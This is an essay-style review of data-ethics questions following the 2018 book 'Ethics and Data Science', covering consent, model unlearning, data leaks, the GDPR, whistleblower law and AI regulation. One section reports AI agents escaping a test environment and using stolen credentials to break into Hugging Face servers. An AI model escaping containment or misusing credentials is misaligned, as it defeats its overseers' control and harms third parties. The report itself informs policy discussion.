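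Solove's argument has three main parts. The first is scale, because a person deals with far too many organizations to study each one's practices. Researchers estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website an American visits would take about 200 hours a year. The second is aggregation, because people decide about one piece of data at a time, but the harm may come years later, when someone combines it with others. The runner in the smart-lock example could read a perfect explanation from each company and still not foresee the burglary. The third is that many privacy harms are small and build up over a long time, so each decision to share can look sensible.

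Loukides came to much the same view six months after the book appeared. In *Rethinking informed consent* (Loukides, 2019), he writes that he is "haunted" by the question of what users are consenting to. The book had already raised the problem of uses nobody has planned yet, and here he adds that refusing may not be realistic, since someone with a chronic illness might depend on a Facebook support group. He draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that what matters is where data travels. He suggests that data carry machine-readable rules about where it may go, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to ask for consent to such flows.

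Neither writer wants to abandon consent. Solove points out that banning uses people would freely choose is paternalistic, and suggests asking them closer to when someone wants to use the data. The deletions at 23andMe support that suggestion, because far more people acted on news of a particular sale than anyone could have expected to act on a clause about a possible one. Clarity still matters, but it helps more with a specific decision than with an open-ended one.

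### Deletion and trained models

In its discussion of control, *Ethics and Data Science* assumes that a company can stop using a record by deleting it. Stopping is harder once the company has trained a model on the record.

Suppose a company has a very simple model that predicts everyone earns £50,000, the average of three salaries (£20,000, £30,000 and £100,000). If the company deletes the highest earner's record but keeps the model, the prediction doesn't change, and anyone who knows the other two salaries can work out the third. To remove that record's influence, the company has to recalculate the average, which falls to £25,000.

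A neural network has no such simple formula. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps, each of which depends on all the earlier ones, so a company can't find one person's contribution and subtract it. The surest way to remove it is to train the model again without that person's data, which takes a lot of computing for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). A company divides its data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so it has to retrain only one of them when someone's data is deleted. This can reduce accuracy, and the company has to set it up before anyone asks for deletion.

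Most people's data probably leaves only a tiny trace in a large model, but models sometimes memorize rare or repeated records. The UK Biobank *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) warns of "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on volunteers' health records to reproduce them. Regulators can order a company to delete models as well as the original data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos.

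### Strava and UK Biobank since 2018

Strava's map combined users' routes into bright lines, which analysts used to trace the outlines of American bases. The Pentagon responded in August 2018 by banning location-tracking apps and devices in operational areas, and Strava changed its map and privacy tools.

The problem persisted in March 2026, when a French sailor posted a 35-minute run that gave away the position of an aircraft carrier, according to Gizmodo's *Strava's Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier*. That summer, a British investigation found more than 1,300 users sharing workouts from American bases in the Middle East, most under their real names, as Phoenix TV's Chinese news site, 凤凰网, reported in *跑步APP泄露基地机密？* (2026). One was a US Navy contractor in Bahrain who used to run laps of a base. After a two-day gap, the contractor's runs reappeared at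 a hotel, which Iran bombed six days later.

Another Chinese report, 华商网's *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026), adds that 76% of the runs recorded at an air base in Jordan began or ended at one group of barracks. Iranian missiles aimed at those barracks killed three American soldiers in July.

It isn't clear that Iran used the app. The investigators showed that the data could reveal where people lived and when they moved, but Iran has not confirmed using it, and an unnamed American official denied that data tracking played a major part in the attacks. Barracks also show up on satellite images. Satter (2026) found in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* that military officials have received reports of adversaries targeting troops with commercially available location data, but such data includes much more than Strava's. Still, the danger that *Ethics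 and Data Science* described in 2018 plainly remains. It now comes from runs that individuals choose to post rather than from the map, and a soldier who posts one may expose everyone else in the building.

UK Biobank, the book's favourable example, has held up less well than its warning. UK Biobank holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers, and "Ethics and Data Science" praised its "sophisticated approach" to opening up different levels of data. From 2012, approved researchers could download much of the data, with names and addresses removed, under a contract that required them to keep it safe and delete it afterwards. UK Biobank did not require new projects to work on its own online platform until 2024. By June 2026, about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies.

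Some researchers had also posted data by accident while sharing their computer code. Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* describes a March 2026 *Guardian* investigation, which reported that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to get such data removed. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, and the newspaper correctly identified a volunteer from two easily known facts. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told volunteers there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified".

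A month later, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer volunteers' records, one of them covering all 500,000 people. Its own monitoring had missed them. Alibaba, which owns the site, took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. UK Biobank closed its platform to researchers and later announced in *UKB-RAP* that it planned to reopen it in stages from September, at first without letting anyone download results.

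*Ethics and Data Science* was not wrong to favour different levels of access. UK Biobank never allowed downloads of whole genome sequences, and the leaks Rocher and Morley describe involved other data. But where UK Biobank relied on contracts instead of technical limits, it had little way of knowing what researchers did with their copies.

### The five Cs and European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect two months before "Ethics and Data Science" came out. The book mentions the GDPR only as an example of control, but the regulation has a counterpart to each of the five Cs.

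| The five Cs | Closest rules in the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Consent | Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give |
| Clarity | Organizations must explain their use of data in plain language |
| Consistency | They must not reuse data for incompatible purposes, and must keep it secure |
| Control | People can see, correct, move and sometimes delete their data, and object to some uses |
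| Consequences | Organizations must assess the impact of high-risk uses in advance |

"Ethics and Data Science" says that the GDPR requires a company to remove users' data "if they so desire", but the right is narrower. A company can refuse if, for example, it has a legal duty to keep the data.

A larger difference is that the GDPR often doesn't require consent. An organization needs one of six legal bases for using personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or "legitimate interests". To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's interests and rights do not outweigh its own. People can then object. A bank might use this basis to detect fraud, since asking suspects for consent would defeat the purpose.

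AI companies use the same basis to train models on public posts. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepted that this can be lawful, depending on the case. It said regulators should consider whether people could reasonably have expected the use, and whether the company reduced the harm, for instance by letting people opt out before training began. The board also said that a trained model is not always anonymous, and that regulators could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully.

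In May 2025 a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive alternative. It also gave weight to the notice users had received and their ability to object or make their posts private. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it did not settle the question for the rest of Europe. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that AI development can count as a legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object. Unless the European Parliament and the member states approve the change, companies still have to pass the ordinary three-part test.

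By the standard in *Ethics and Data Science*, Meta's opt-out approach gives users some control but does not get their consent. Users also have to object themselves, and if they do so after training has finished, the model may already have learned from their posts.

### People who never gave their data

Consent, clarity and control all concern a service's users, but a data product can affect people who have never used it. Examples include the Facebook friends of people who took Cambridge Analytica's quiz, and people without a Facebook account who appear in other people's posts. Patil gave Kampfe the example of two parents who both have their DNA tested and so reveal much of their child's. The parents' account settings can protect the child's interests only if the parents think to use them. A lender may also use a model trained entirely on other people's records to reject an applicant. Only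 the fifth C, consequences, clearly covers these people, because it includes a question about harm to a group, but it gives them no say. The GDPR does somewhat better, since it gives rights to anyone whose personal data an organization holds, whether or not they signed up for anything.

*Ethics and Data Science* also gives no advice about what to do when the Cs conflict, as they often do in health research. Patil told Kampfe that families of children with rare genetic diseases may want data shared more widely in the hope of a cure, while other patients want it kept private. Rocher and Morley note that people from minority ethnic groups in Britain are among the least willing to share their health data, often for good historical reasons, and among the most likely to suffer from medical AI that fits them poorly. Giving people control protects those who refuse to share their data, but it can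 make the data worse for others in the same group and their diagnoses less accurate. When UK Biobank closed its platform to protect its volunteers, it also interrupted the medical research they had volunteered for.

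## Ethics as the job of the team and the company

When a checklist reveals a problem, or two of the Cs conflict, someone has to decide what to do, and it is rarely the person who noticed. Patil, Mason and Loukides (2018) argue in *Data's day of reckoning* that individual responsibility is therefore not enough. Colleagues can easily overrule one team member who objects to a plan, and without support from the organization the objection usually goes no further. Pravahan's refusal at AT&T ended in much the same way.

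"Ethics and Data Science" calls for ethics to become part of a company's culture, as security is gradually doing. It admits that ethics is harder, but doesn't fully explain why. A company that loses its data suffers for it, whereas an unfair model mainly harms the people it misjudges. The essay comes close to this point when it observes that the incentives of companies that own data products have not matched the good of their users.

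### The six proposals

On a Toyota production line, any worker who saw a problem could pull the andon cord and halt the line. Managers and workers then discussed it, made improvements and restarted. Loukides, Mason and Patil want every member of a data team to have a virtual cord that keeps a product or feature offline until the team has dealt with the issue. This is their boldest proposal, because it would let a junior data scientist stop a launch. But people agree more readily on whether a bolt is loose than on whether a model is unfair. Suppose someone halts the lender's loan model because half of group B's borrowers will default. Colleagues could reply that the error rates match, and both sides would be right. The essay doesn't say who would decide when to restart.

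A dissent channel would let someone who loses such an argument take their concern above their managers. The US State Department has one that lets any diplomat reach the Secretary of State, and American health plans have a compliance officer who reports directly to the board. Loukides, Mason and Patil suggest that an outside body, such as the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, could also receive and investigate reports from a company's staff, mostly in confidence.

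Loukides, Mason and Patil would start even earlier, with hiring. Their interview question is about a company that wants to evaluate individuals using demographic data but is not supposed to use race. The candidate has to say what they would do on discovering that other variables act as a proxy for race.

Deleting the proxy may not solve the problem. If nine in ten applicants from one postcode are black and one in ten from the next, a model that marks down the first postcode will have much the same effect as one that uses race directly. Without the postcode, the model might pick up the same pattern from schools or shopping habits, and a lender that keeps no record of race can't easily check. Loukides, Mason and Patil want to hear how a candidate thinks about this, including whether the product only makes recommendations or decides who gets a service.

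Product reviews should also assess a product's effect on people, much as an environmental impact statement does for a construction project. Loukides, Mason and Patil mention a social impact statement for algorithms, which developers would revisit during design, before launch and after launch, but they think a checklist is the best tool for the job.

"Ethics and Data Science" argues for diverse teams, starting with the example of an automated passport system that kept telling people of Asian ancestry to open their eyes when their eyes were already open. Team members from the populations a product affects would notice such faults first. It adds that outside reviewers and a varied group of test users can catch what the team misses. They are needed because hiring can bring in only some of the people affected. For example, few people who have trouble getting a loan work on credit models.

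The last proposal is that companies publish their own principles. "Ethics and Data Science" approves of Google's new AI principles, which were far more specific than its old motto, "Don't be evil", and cites Kairos, a face recognition company that refused to work with law enforcement. It also warns that protests and resignations were needed to get Google to adopt its principles, and that organizations often point to their principles to distract from unethical projects.

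### What researchers have found inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the review is a much better guide to what practitioners experience than to which arrangements make products fairer. Few looked at generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia.

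Companies have moved some way toward what the book recommended. In the early studies, work on fairness depended on individual advocates, and developers sometimes found bias "by happenstance". Studies since 2023 describe dedicated roles, regular fairness tests and internal audits. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation.

The premise about lone objectors has also held up well. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Product teams set deadlines that left time only for shallow tests. Leaders pushed back when addressing a concern would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners burned out, and others avoided the work because they could get more resources elsewhere, while startups had even fewer resources to give it.

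Practitioners used four main arguments to win their managers' support: the work need not take much effort, it would pay off in the long run, customers wanted it, and the law did or soon would require it. According to several studies, the appeal to profit risks turning ethics into branding. Deng and colleagues conclude that companies need dedicated staff, routes for raising concerns and explicit authority to decide. "Ethics and Data Science" had already called for such routes, and its andon cord gives everyone the authority to stop work. It offers less guidance on who has the authority to settle the matter afterwards.

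### Google's principles

"Ethics and Data Science" praised Google's AI principles in 2018. The principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google released them after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI.

Google dropped the list in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote in a company blog post that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons or surveillance by name.

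A company can withdraw the principles it publishes, which is a weakness whether or not the new policy is right. The employees who won the pledge in 2018 had no vote on its removal. Publishing the list did have one benefit, which was that outsiders could see exactly what Google had given up because it had named particular uses. That would have been impossible with "Don't be evil".

### OpenAI's dismissals and the law on whistleblowers

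In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

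OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason for the dismissals. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI cites a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their letter to the company's safety oversight groups states that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged others from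 disagreeing openly.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but the case shows a gap in the 2018 proposal. Loukides, Mason and Patil wanted staff to be able to take concerns to an outside body, and any useful report to one is likely to contain something confidential. Unless the company has agreed in advance what staff may share, an employee can regard such a conversation as part of the job while the company treats it as a breach of policy.

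Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, so they offer little help to someone who reports a danger that is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In August 2026, federal proposals to protect AI whistleblowers were still before Congress.

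California has gone further with SB 53, a law signed in September 2025 that covers developers of the most powerful AI models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a breach of the law to the authorities, and that employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which is very close to the book's dissent channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and report to the board every quarter.

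The protection has large gaps. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety tests. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. An employee can also sue for damages, and the employer then bears the burden of proof. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

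The people the law protects can report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. The law also does little for most of the book's readers. If a data scientist thinks a loan model is unfair, California's general whistleblower protection applies if they have good reason to believe the model breaks the law, but it doesn't cover reporting a model that is harmful but legal. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, so it too covers only reports of lawbreaking.

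### Teaching and regulation

"Ethics and Data Science" compares the teaching of ethics to the teaching of computer security, which it treats as a bad example. Universities usually offer security as a separate, optional course. A student can therefore pass a database course without learning about SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. The automatic grader doesn't check whether the student's code is vulnerable, so the student loses no marks. Loukides, Mason and Patil want every technical course to include ethics and security in its assignments and marks, and employers to run refresher courses.

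The evidence supports the book on the need for training. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners, including those responsible for this work, often lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the data on sex, the same tempting mistake as in the interview question about race. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked the ones that made their model look fair. Better courses could prevent such mistakes, but they wouldn't give practitioners more time before a launch.

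"Ethics and Data Science" (2018) is cautious about regulation. It says that "we may need to consider" it, and notes that other fields acquired binding rules after their own scandals. But Loukides, Mason and Patil expect policy to lag behind technology, and worry that the people who write it often lack technical knowledge. They also reject the popular suggestion of copying the institutional review boards that approve medical experiments in advance. They consider such boards too complex and too slow to adapt, and point out that the Obama administration spent nearly eight years trying to update the rules on consent.

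Loukides, Mason and Patil were right that the law lags behind technology. SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

But Deng and colleagues found that companies often hire staff and write policies because they expect regulation, before anyone enforces it. Practitioners in Europe were also more aware of these issues, and often credited EU rules such as the GDPR. Some researchers have proposed review boards for algorithms. The few that exist often lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process, which is a bigger problem than slowness.

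### Green's objection

Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, argues that the movement for data ethics, including Patil's call for a code, is too narrow. Green uses "politics" to mean how a society decides "who gets what, when, how", not just parties and elections. Data scientists who build systems for hiring, policing or welfare already take part in those decisions, and claiming to be neutral amounts to supporting the existing arrangement.

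His main complaints are that data ethics treats harm as a design problem, that it has no way to hold violators accountable, and that it hides disagreement about what is good behind vague principles. One of his examples is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It could be accurate and pass every fairness test, yet still do harm by making an unjust system of punishment look scientific. He also accuses technology companies of using the language of ethics to resist regulation.

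"Ethics and Data Science" partly answers the complaint about accountability. It blames companies' incentives as well as developers' ignorance, warns about principles that serve as a distraction, and does not rule out regulation. Its account of Google even supports Green, because the principles came from collective protest, which is politics in his sense.

The six proposals do much less to answer Green's other two complaints. All of them leave the final decision with the company. Outsiders might be recruited, or might review or test a product, but they cannot refuse it. None of the thirteen questions is about whether the system should be built at all. A team working on the reoffending tool could pull the andon cord over a biased dataset, fix the data and restart without discussing whether courts should use such predictions. Green wants data scientists to work with affected communities to decide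 what to build. That is a better way to choose a project, though an employee who tried it would still need managers willing to listen.

### Three later frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary. It groups its advice into four functions, which a lender might apply to a loan model as follows:

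- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the model's risks, up to the company's executives.
- **Map:** describe what the model is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test it, for example for disparate error rates.
- **Manage:** act on the results, which may mean changing the model or withdrawing it.

Much of the content of these actions overlaps with the book's checklist, though NIST says they are not a checklist or necessarily steps to follow in order. NIST asks for diverse teams and a way to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended, and adds that someone must be responsible for switching it off. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

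ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI. Senior managers must set a policy and assign responsibilities, and the organization must assess its systems' impact on people, keep records and audit itself regularly. The standard also includes a process for staff to report concerns. An outside auditor can certify the organization, which goes beyond anything in the book. But the certificate covers the management system rather than each product, so a lender could earn one and still have a loan model that many people would call unfair.

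The EU AI Act is law, and its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Several of the checklist's questions reappear as duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system.

| The checklist asks about | Duty for high-risk systems |
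|---|---|
| Fair and representative training data, and sources of bias | Use suitably representative data, examine it for bias and reduce any bias found |
| Attack and abuse | Assess foreseeable misuse and protect the system against attacks |
| Shutting the software down | Let the people overseeing the system halt it |
| Monitoring for drift | Monitor the system after release and report serious incidents |
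| Disparate error rates | Document accuracy for particular groups, where appropriate |

The Act's wording is more exact than the checklist's. Under *Article 10 data and data governance*, for instance, providers must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. *Article 14 human oversight* mentions a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state. This is narrower than an andon cord, because it is for whoever oversees the running system, not for every developer who has doubts about it. The Act doesn't require a diverse team, and it leaves consent largely to the GDPR. People affected by some decisions can ask for an explanation or complain to a regulator, but this is less than the redress the checklist asks about.

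As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and delayed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing the Act.

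Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of most hiring and credit systems can assess their own systems, while some biometric systems and many regulated products need an independent assessor.

The Act won't specify which of the two fairness tests the lender must satisfy. But the company will have to name the people responsible for compliance and document the trade-offs it made in meeting the rules, and a regulator will be able to ask for that record. A data scientist who loses the argument inside the company will at least know that a regulator may read how the decision was made.
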